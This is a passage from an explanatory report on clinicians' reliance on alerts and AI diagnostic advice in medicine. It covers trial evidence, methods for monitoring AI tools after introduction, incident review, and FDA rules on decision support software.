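| Obeys everything | 5 of 5 | 95 of 95 | 0% | – |

A doctor who responds correctly to every alert can have the same override rate as one who dismisses every important alert. The share of overrides that are appropriate is hardly more informative, because if 95% of alerts should be overridden, a doctor who dismisses them all unread still scores 95%. A hospital needs to measure the share of important alerts that its doctors heed, which requires reviewing the accepted alerts as well as the dismissed ones to judge which were important.

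According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, intensive care doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. At those rates, doctors would override 76 of every 100 alerts appropriately, override 14 inappropriately and accept 10. Even if all 10 accepted alerts were important, doctors would have dismissed 14 of the 24 important alerts, or nearly 60%.

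### How clinicians learn to dismiss alerts

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that can follow too many alerts, especially irrelevant ones. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (2020), Baysari, Zheng and colleagues propose that alert fatigue is partly learned. A doctor who overrides an alert can finish the order at once and usually sees no bad consequence. Reading the alert takes time and brings no visible reward, so overriding becomes a habit.

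In a study of alert frequency, 127 university students each entered 60 prescriptions in a commercial prescribing system. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group. All the students then entered the same 20 prescriptions, with 10 alerts. The 10% group kept each new alert open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds in the 50% group and 10.2 seconds in the 80% group. Whether the earlier alerts had been relevant made no difference, perhaps because nobody told the students whether their responses were right.

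The experiment supports the first part of the explanation better than the second. Students who had seen many alerts spent less time on them but responded correctly about as often as students who had seen few (86.2% compared with 86.7%). Some of the time saved may reflect practice, since the high-frequency group had already dealt with 48 alert windows and the low-frequency group with six. Baysari and colleagues also did not vary the feedback, so the idea that its absence teaches people to override alerts is still a hypothesis.

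Overriding alerts can seem safe because it rarely causes harm. If 5% of alerts are important and ignoring an important one harms the patient one time in 20, a doctor who overrides everything will harm, on average, one patient per 400 alerts. The doctor may never hear about that patient, and the other 399 overrides will seem to have been right.

Clinicians are also more likely to dismiss alerts that appear at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the patient's resuscitation status. The clinician dismissed the request, which might have been worth answering later, because updating the status "right then is not a priority".

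### Physicians who do not use a correct diagnosis

Diagnostic advice is usually harder to dismiss by reflex than a drug alert, but physicians still reject much of it. The best-known sign is a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave some physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians scored only 2 percentage points higher than physicians with only conventional resources (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group (2 to 30).

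Physicians' rejection of correct advice explains at most part of those 16 lost points. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and a third of the physicians in the GPT-4 group had used the chatbot at most once, so some may never have received the right answer. The trial also did not record what physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4, so nobody can calculate how often they turned down a correct suggestion.

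A later study, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), did record physicians' answers before they saw GPT-4's advice. The 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered four multiple-choice questions, saw or requested GPT-4's advice after each, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

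These physicians were willing to change their minds, particularly on the first question, where only 12% had initially chosen to send the patient to the emergency department. However, the study used a single case, and no control group answered twice without advice. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave the wrong advice, recommending a stress test within two to three days, which 62% of the physicians had initially chosen.

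Dermatologists in a German study hardly changed their answers in response to AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, before and after seeing an AI rating. They told the dermatologists that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

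The dermatologists followed the AI's correct advice in 139 of the 1,384 cases where their own answer was wrong, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. They kept their own correct answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%. They therefore missed 1,245 corrections and changed 82 correct answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but accepting every AI rating would have raised it to 79%.

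The scoring somewhat exaggerates the under-reliance. Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after a correct warning of cancer was still counted as wrong. But on average, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating, so most of them did give it little weight. By comparison, the RAIR was about 38% among Goddard's GPs and 64% among the physicians who used CORA, the LLM system that cited its sources.

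The way researchers record responses can also inflate estimates of under-reliance. Choudhury and colleagues' experiment recorded 112 rejections of correct recommendations, but the researchers had classified 50 unrecorded responses as rejections. Some of the apparent rejections may therefore have come from participants who ran out of time.

### Whether newer trials have closed the gap

Newer trials have found a smaller gap between physicians using an LLM and the LLM alone. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial and found that physicians using a customized GPT-4 scored 2 to 5 points lower than GPT-4 alone, depending on when they saw its advice. The difference was not statistically significant.

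Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system, because GPT-4 alone performed about as well as it had in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but their physicians were also more used to chatbots, with 27 of the 70 using generative AI at least weekly, compared with eight of the 50 in 2024. The advice also made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's assessment, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

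The gap was much larger in a trial of difficult kidney cases with GPT-5, a stronger model. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time, clinicians who saw its suggestions 57.5%, and clinicians without AI 37.2%. The suggestions closed about half of the gap between unaided clinicians and GPT-5.

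In 178 cases, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Clinicians corrected their answers in 85 of these cases, a RAIR of 48%. They did not have to write a prompt, so poor prompting cannot explain the 93 answers left uncorrected. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so this is not evidence that clinicians resisted wrong advice 99% of the time.

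Clinicians in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw any suggestions, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. The AI group may by chance have included less able clinicians, or its members may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise. A hospital that measures improvement only from the first answer to the second could therefore overestimate the tool's benefit.

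The size of the benefit may also depend on the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than how to diagnose them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

### Why guarding against one error can increase the other

The German dermatologists who trusted the AI more followed more of its correct advice, but also more of its wrong advice. More experienced dermatologists trusted it less and followed less of both. These are correlations, but they suggest that simply lowering trust will reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance.

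The earlier example of 1,000 cases, in which right advice could correct the clinician in 180 and wrong advice could mislead them in 80, shows how costly this can be. For a warning that raises RSR by *s* percentage points and lowers RAIR by *r* points, the change in the number of right answers is

(80*s* − 180*r*) / 100

If the warning raises RSR by 10 points, clinicians keep eight right answers they would otherwise have abandoned. If it also lowers RAIR by 5 points, they reject nine corrections they would otherwise have accepted, and patients are slightly worse off overall. With a more accurate tool, a smaller fall in RAIR is enough to cancel the benefit.

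The formula counts all errors equally, but a hospital may not want to. A department might accept several missed corrections of minor diagnoses to prevent one wrong operation, but it can only make that choice if it measures both rates. Helping clinicians tell right advice from wrong, for example by showing them a passage that actually proves the answer, could improve both rates at once.

### Showing fewer alerts

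The best evidence for removing drug alerts comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024), Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues switched the units, in random order, to software that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations given fell by 12% after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

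Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the change introduced alerts instead of reducing them, so the 12% combines two different effects. The trial's main outcome also covered only high-risk combinations, so it could not show whether the combinations that the software no longer flagged harmed patients.

Hospitals can remove some alerts at little risk. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted physicians to verify a patient's home medicines when they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Physicians were right to dismiss it, and changing the trigger would lose nothing. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a Japanese hospital that surveyed its doctors and then removed two types of alert it judged not critical to safety, including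 one that only stated that a drug was powerful.

The uncertain benefit of alerts to patients strengthens the case for removing them. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). This interval includes both a large benefit and a moderate harm.

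But useful alerts can be switched off along with useless ones. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a study in which researchers first ran an alert for sinus infections silently and then displayed it to doctors. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and doctors took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. The study compared two periods, so other changes could have contributed, although supportive care for the same condition hardly changed. If the alert caused the whole rise, switching it off would deprive 23 of every 100 such patients of the best treatment.

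### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can keep an alert but make it less intrusive. An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses three levels of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
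|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Downgrading an alert to a reminder is therefore almost the same as switching it off. If 1% of the reminders had concerned serious errors, doctors would have issued more than 500 such prescriptions in a year. For mandatory stops, the 96.9% reflects the fact that the software blocked doctors from proceeding, not that they agreed with it. These stops can do harm when the rule is wrong or the patient needs the drug despite the risk. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* lists 13 randomized trials of alerts. The alerts improved prescribing in eight of them, but researchers ended one trial early because of unintended consequences.

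The Shanghai figures also show how much one rule can change a hospital's override rate. In April 2024, pharmacists corrected the software's dosing rule for a children's nasal spray. Flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year the hospital stopped 85% of them. It stopped 33% of all flagged prescriptions, but only 24% when the spray is excluded, so the overall rate could improve without doctors becoming more attentive.

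### Filtering alerts by patient history

Many alerts are accurate in general but irrelevant to the patient. In Alabama, only 9.7% of the allergy alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the prescribed drug before. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could use this history to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts, potentially without risk.

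The lower figure is easier to defend because it covers patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The other 18% had received it only before then, and in some cases that dose may have caused the reaction. Even patients who received a later dose may not have tolerated the drug.

The broader filter would also have hidden most of the alerts that prescribers accepted. According to the published counts, they accepted 1,074 alerts in 2023, and 718 of those concerned patients who had received the drug before. Some of these acceptances may have led to needless changes, but a hospital should review them before hiding such alerts. The alerts left after filtering would not have been more convincing either, since prescribers overrode 98.8% of those too.

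Doctors may be more likely to follow advice that includes more specific information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode only 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 4% for those who had not. Earlier use is some evidence that a patient isn't allergic to a drug, but it is weaker evidence against a risk that builds up with continued use.

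Some software learns which alerts each prescriber tends to dismiss, then suppresses them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that this is feasible at single sites. However, software trained on overrides could suppress alerts that doctors are wrong to dismiss. In Alabama, for example, it might suppress alerts for life-threatening allergies, because doctors there override nearly all of those as well.

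### Feedback on overrides

Baysari and colleagues recommend telling prescribers what happened after they dismissed an alert, which would give them feedback they currently lack. The idea has little direct support so far. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment received feedback after every case and still made many errors in both directions.

A colleague's immediate response may work better than a later report. At a hospital in Shanghai, pharmacists could review a flagged prescription when the doctor gave a reason for keeping it. They disapproved of 220 prescriptions, and the hospital stopped 139 of them (63%). But pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of flagged prescriptions, and if they did not respond within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription. A hospital could reserve this review for alerts about the most dangerous prescriptions.

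Pharmacists can also check a sample of dismissed alerts before the hospital removes that type of alert. If they review 300 and find none that were important, the true share of important alerts could still be as high as 1%. Removing an alert that appears 50,000 times a year could then lose up to 500 important warnings a year, so a hospital should review a much larger sample when the possible harm is severe.

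## Monitoring use and investigating errors after introduction

Prescribing software records every alert that a doctor overrides, but when a doctor accepts a tool's wrong diagnosis, the record looks the same as it would for a correct one. A hospital therefore has to plan how it will find such errors. It can seldom rely on earlier research instead. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers have evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA has authorized.

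### Running the tool without showing its output

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a tool analyzes data from current patients but clinicians do not see the results. It is a longer version of the scope-check step in which a department tries the tool on 100 local recordings.

*The silent trial* describes a model for predicting which infants had a kidney swollen by blocked urine flow. In development its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random infant with the condition above one without it, was 0.90. In the silent trial, where clinicians did not see the predictions, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

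Silent trials can also reveal mistakes in how developers chose their data. *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 paper on hospital software for running such trials, gives the example of developers who exclude patients based on facts that nobody would know at the time of the prediction.

Because clinicians work without the tool in this phase, their ordinary reports provide the unaided judgments that are hard to collect later. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), uses them in a model audit for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays:

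enhanced detection rate = cases the AI flagged and the report missed / all confirmed cases

Suppose 50 patients have a collapsed lung, radiologists reading without the AI miss six, and the AI flags four of those six. The tool could add at most those four detections, or 8% of the 50 patients. Radiologists may dismiss some of the four flags. They may also miss a collapsed lung that they would have found alone, because the AI did not mark it. If they missed two this way, the tool would add at most two detections overall.

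Hiding the AI's results from radiologists is an ethical problem because a hidden flag may be the only sign of a finding the radiologist missed. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which the team reviewed the outputs only afterwards, so the AI could not help or harm any patient. For a condition that can kill within hours, a department could ask a doctor who is not reporting the scans to check the hidden flags the same day.

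Many silent trials omit the most useful step, which is checking the AI's outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that papers overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUC, and that far fewer made this check. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, called the lack of guidance on these trials "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

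### From a pilot to wider use

Clinicians can make errors in using a tool only once they see its output, so a department should start with a pilot involving a few clinicians. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends using this pilot to test whether advice reaches the right person in time, whether clinicians understand it, why they override it and whether it changes decisions as intended. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* also recommends having a tested fallback for when the tool fails. A department can test its fallback by switching the tool off for a morning.

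Ten clinicians who each use the tool on five cases a day will produce 1,000 cases in four weeks. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, it will give wrong advice in about 50 of them. Volunteers may be keener or more careful than their colleagues, so the department should keep checking as more people join.

It should also agree on stopping rules before the pilot begins, because people who have spent months introducing a tool may explain away bad results. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* proposes predefined triggers for retraining, restricting or withdrawing a tool.

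Some warning signs can be detected without confirmed diagnoses. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the share of examinations that the AI flagged, to nearly half. At a site that reads 50 mammograms a day, flags would rise from about eight to about 24, and a daily count would reveal the change at once. The team recalibrated the AI for the new software, and the rate returned to an acceptable level.

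Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from chance. In another of the college's examples, disagreement between the AI and radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a review of the cases and closer monitoring. This rise could well be due to chance if each audit covered 100 cases, but almost certainly not if each covered 400. A stopping rule should therefore specify the number of cases as well as the limit.

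A rule that triggers a review only when clinicians disagree with the tool more often would miss growing over-reliance, which makes disagreement fall. An unexplained fall in disagreement should also trigger a review.

### What to log

| | Silent phase | Pilot | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | The ordinary report | Every case, before the advice appears | A random sample of cases |
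| Advice | Stored but hidden | Stored, with the software version | Stored, with the software version |
| Whether the clinician opened it | – | Yes or no, and for how long | Yes or no, and for how long |
| Final decision | Same as the unaided judgment | Decision and reason for any change | Decision and reason for any override |
| Confirmed diagnosis | All disagreements and a sample of agreements | All disagreements and a sample of agreements | A random sample, plus every known error |

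The confirmed diagnosis may arrive months later, from a biopsy, a follow-up scan or another hospital, so someone has to be responsible for adding it to the record. Even if the log shows that a clinician opened the advice, they may not have read it carefully. In the prescribing experiment, students often opened the right drug entry and still prescribed the dangerous medicine.

### Why the overall agreement rate misleads

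The rate at which clinicians agree with the tool is easy to calculate, but it rises both when the tool is accurate and when clinicians accept its output uncritically. The table compares two hypothetical departments.

| Per 1,000 cases | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 940 | 900 |
| Clinician agreed with right advice | 930 | 860 |
| Tool wrong | 60 | 100 |
| Clinician agreed with wrong advice | 10 | 80 |
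| Overall agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement when the tool was wrong | 17% | 80% |

Two departments can have the same overall rate of agreement with an AI tool even if clinicians in one catch most of its errors and clinicians in the other catch few. Monitoring should therefore track how often clinicians agree with the tool when it is wrong.

Some of the agreement between clinicians' reports and a tool's wrong outputs is coincidence, because many of the same cases are hard for both. In the lung pathology trial, most pathologists who matched the model's errors had also been wrong without it. Each site can measure this coincidence during the silent phase, when clinicians can't see the tool's outputs. If reports match the tool's wrong outputs 30% of the time in that phase and 50% once the outputs are visible, the tool's influence probably explains the extra 20 points. But with only 50 wrong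 outputs in each phase, the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points either way.

The choice of reference standard can also hide over-reliance. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's outcome as the standard, but its model audit for collapsed lungs compares the AI with the radiologist's report. An expert examines only the cases where they disagree. If both the AI and the radiologist miss a collapsed lung, the audit counts the case as a true negative.

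Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung, the AI flags 80 of them, and radiologists working alone find all 100. An audit that compares the AI's output with the radiologists' reports correctly puts the AI's sensitivity at 80%. If radiologists who see the AI's output miss 10 of the 20 cases the AI misses, only 90 cases will appear in the reports. The AI's measured sensitivity will rise to 80 out of 90, or 89%, although the AI has not changed and radiologists have missed ten cases they would have found without it. To detect this, an expert would have to read a random sample of the cases in which the AI and the report agree, without seeing either.

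### What a clean audit can rule out

Suppose a department audits 300 random cases and finds no harmful reversals, in which a clinician abandons a right answer for the tool's wrong one. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)^300

If the true rate of harmful reversals were 1%, an audit of 300 cases would have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99^300). By the usual 95% standard, finding none is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%. More generally, zero events in *n* cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n*. In a hospital that uses the tool on 20,000 patients a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 harmful reversals annually.

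The audit is even weaker evidence of how well clinicians resist wrong advice. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians would have been right in 60% of those, a harmful reversal was possible in only nine of the 300 cases. Finding none in nine is compatible with clinicians giving in as often as 28% of the time. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 29 such cases without a reversal, and therefore an audit of about 970 random cases.

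A department can find harmful reversals, in which a clinician abandons a correct judgement to follow wrong advice, more quickly by starting from the tool's known errors than by reviewing a random sample. Staff identify patients whose confirmed diagnosis differed from the tool's advice, then check what the clinician did. This gives the department more relevant cases, but it still needs the random sample to estimate how often harm occurs. A seeded-error test, which deliberately shows clinicians wrong advice, can create many more opportunities for harmful reversals, but under artificial conditions.

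### An audit of LLM advice in Kenyan clinics

Some of the most detailed evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. In 2024, these clinicians could press a button in the patient's record to get advice from GPT-4o. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians compare the notes from before and after the advice in 1,469 consultations.

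The physicians judged that 115 of the outputs (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes. In 547 consultations, the clinicians' own first notes contained a safety concern, and the advice led them to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). Agweyu and colleagues concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

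This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Clinicians had to change the plan to benefit from helpful advice, but they could "adopt" some harmful outputs by changing nothing, because those outputs endorsed a mistake already in the notes. When the researchers rechecked the outputs rated as major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgment and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already entered.

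The more common problem was that clinicians ignored helpful advice from the LLM and kept a risky plan, which happened in 362 consultations. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the LLM's advice, but clinicians adopted only 67 harmful recommendations, so the true rate of harm among such cases could still be as high as 4%. The audit also could not establish what clinicians would have done without the LLM, since they might have planned a change before asking it but not yet typed it.

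### A randomized trial in the same clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Penda Health's tool, which by then gave its advice automatically and marked it green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

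Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the LLM and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the raw difference, perhaps because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients were in the LLM group and 24 were in the group without it.

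The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large increase is unlikely, but a modest benefit is possible.

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the LLM. A safety board examined the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. In the final analysis, 14 patients in the LLM group and 17 in the other group were hospitalized or died (odds ratio 0.77, 0.30 to 1.94), a result compatible with nearly double the odds in the LLM group. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues call the LLM "safe" in their summary, but the data better support their warning that finding no difference is not evidence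 of equal safety.

The trial also measured how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. A panel of family physicians rated the LLM's advice as mostly or definitely safe for 918 alerts and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree for 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinician had followed at least some of the advice but presumably left out something the panel thought important. Because nearly all the advice was sound, under-reliance must have been far more common than over-reliance.

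Forty-two unsafe outputs are too few to measure over-reliance well, because the share that clinicians followed could be estimated only to within about 15 percentage points. Reviewing red alerts also misses cases in which the LLM wrongly showed green.

Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the LLM group's notes as more appropriate (odds ratios about 1.7 for each), but clinicians could copy the LLM's suggestions into their notes, so better notes do not necessarily mean better care. A configuration error in the trial also gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the LLM, affecting 45 consultations. A hospital could make the same mistake, which is a reason to log whether clinicians could see the advice.

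### What doctors' notes can reveal

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Some of the patients described their symptoms to the chatbot, which wrote a report with up to three possible diagnoses. The specialist read the report for about 15 seconds before the visit. Visits were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own (3.1 minutes compared with 4.4).

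The researchers' software detected no adoption of the chatbot's text in a sample of 876 notes (P = 0.81), which they called compelling evidence against direct adoption. But the researchers had specialists view the report only on the patient's phone to prevent copying, so a hospital that puts such reports into its electronic record cannot expect the same result.

Specialists could also have adopted too few of the chatbot's errors for the software to detect. If the chatbot was wrong in 5% of cases and specialists adopted half of those errors, about 14 of the 576 notes from chatbot patients would contain an adopted error, written in the specialist's own words.

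Specialists' diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7% of the notes and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. The rest were blank, so agreement was at least 92% among the notes that contained a diagnosis. This could mean that the chatbot was accurate or that specialists deferred to it, and the trial did not record their diagnoses before they read the report.

### Reviewing an incident

When a patient is harmed, reviewers should first reconstruct the tool's input and output, what the user saw and what the user then did. They can then consider five possible causes separately, since one incident may have several.

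The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hypothetical case in which an emergency department uses an AI triage tool to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child with bleeding in the brain is scanned, but the tool isn't approved for children and doesn't prioritize the scan. The radiographer who takes the scan notices the abnormality but tells nobody, assuming that the tool will flag it. The radiologist finds the bleed several hours later.

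| Possible cause | Question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Did the tool fail on a case it was designed for? | No, the maker had not designed it for children |
| Out-of-scope use | Was the patient, task or setting outside the intended use? | Yes, staff relied on an adult tool for a child |
| Misleading display | Could the screen have misled a user? | Yes, adults' and children's scans shared one list and were hard to tell apart |
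| Missed verification | Did someone fail to check the result against other evidence? | Yes, the radiographer saw the abnormality but did not check that the tool had flagged it |
| Ignored advice | Did someone dismiss a correct result? | No, the tool had given no warning |

A review that concluded only that "the AI missed a bleed" would refer the problem to the manufacturer, although the tool had not failed at its intended task. In the college's account, the department kept the tool for adults and changed the list so that every child's head CT goes to the top. This is better than a reminder because it works even when staff forget the tool's limits. But it doesn't correct the radiographer's assumption, which would be just as dangerous if the tool missed a bleed in an adult, so the college also suggests that radiographers report critical findings directly to the radiologist.

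Real cases can be harder to classify. In one case from the Kenyan audit, a clinician followed a harmful LLM recommendation and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. The output was wrong, and the clinician may also have failed to verify it against a guideline, but clinical notes may not record whether they consulted one.

### Why incident reports rarely identify use errors

Hospitals in the UK can report AI incidents through their own systems and to the MHRA, the national regulator of medical devices. The Royal College of Radiologists defines an incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury or affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Many use errors would qualify, but staff can only report those they notice. A doctor who has accepted an AI tool's wrong diagnosis believes it is right, so has no reason to report it. If another hospital corrects the diagnosis a year later,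 its staff may not know that a tool was involved.

Reports also tend to describe the device rather than how it was used. The college suggests asking suppliers to provide the software version, device identifier and error logs for reports to the MHRA. These details can help explain a wrong output, but they don't show whether the doctor had a different diagnosis in mind, opened the advice or looked at the image. Some tools may fall outside device reporting. Kenya's device regulator, for example, decided that the LLM in the Penda Health trial was beyond its remit.

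Reporting takes time as well, and each new tool adds to the work. In *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), the same college calls for a single national monitoring system through which clinicians could easily flag AI errors and departments would quickly hear of problems elsewhere. Such a system could reveal faults that each hospital sees only once or twice, but it would miss most over-reliance on AI if it depended on clinicians to notice their own mistakes.

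A report form could help by recording what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, whether they opened it, what they checked it against and what they did next. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* similarly proposes that hospitals monitor overrides, off-label use and staff training alongside the model's performance. Little is known about whether such systems work in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many recommendations for monitoring but little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their tools.

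## Legal duties and malpractice liability

The logs and incident reviews that help a hospital find use errors can also become evidence if a patient sues or a regulator investigates. Regulators mostly act before anyone is hurt, by deciding which tools need authorization and what makers must tell users, while courts decide afterwards who should compensate the patient.

### Decision support that US law exempts

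In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Makers of excluded software do not need FDA authorization, so a hospital cannot assume that anyone outside the company has checked its accuracy. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software qualifies only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

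1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

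The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated it. The software should also show when patient information is missing or unexpected.

| Tool | Likely status under the guidance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction alerts | Not a device, if the prescriber can review the basis | They compare the patient's record with drug labeling |
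| ECG software that detects atrial fibrillation | Device | It analyzes a pattern and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Marks on mammograms | Device | The software analyzes an image |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values | Usually exempt or left alone, if the physician can review the basis | It uses medical information and leaves the decision to the physician |

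The FDA treats a photograph of a rash as a medical image, so an LLM product could count as a device when a doctor uploads one but go unregulated when the doctor types in the patient's symptoms.

The exemption depends on what the maker intends, so software can qualify even if clinicians seldom review the basis of its advice. The FDA says only that some makers "may need to perform usability testing" on this point. Testing whether clinicians catch deliberately inserted errors would provide better evidence, because clinicians who can review the advice may not review it well. The physicians who used CORA could read every passage it cited, but they still sometimes replaced their correct answers with its wrong ones.

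The FDA recommends that drug interaction alerts link directly to a trusted, current source. Such a link cannot help when the software fails to flag a danger, as in the prescribing experiment. The fourth criterion therefore protects more against commission errors than against omission errors.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a minor correction on January 29. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer more than one option to avoid regulation, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. The FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a tool may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

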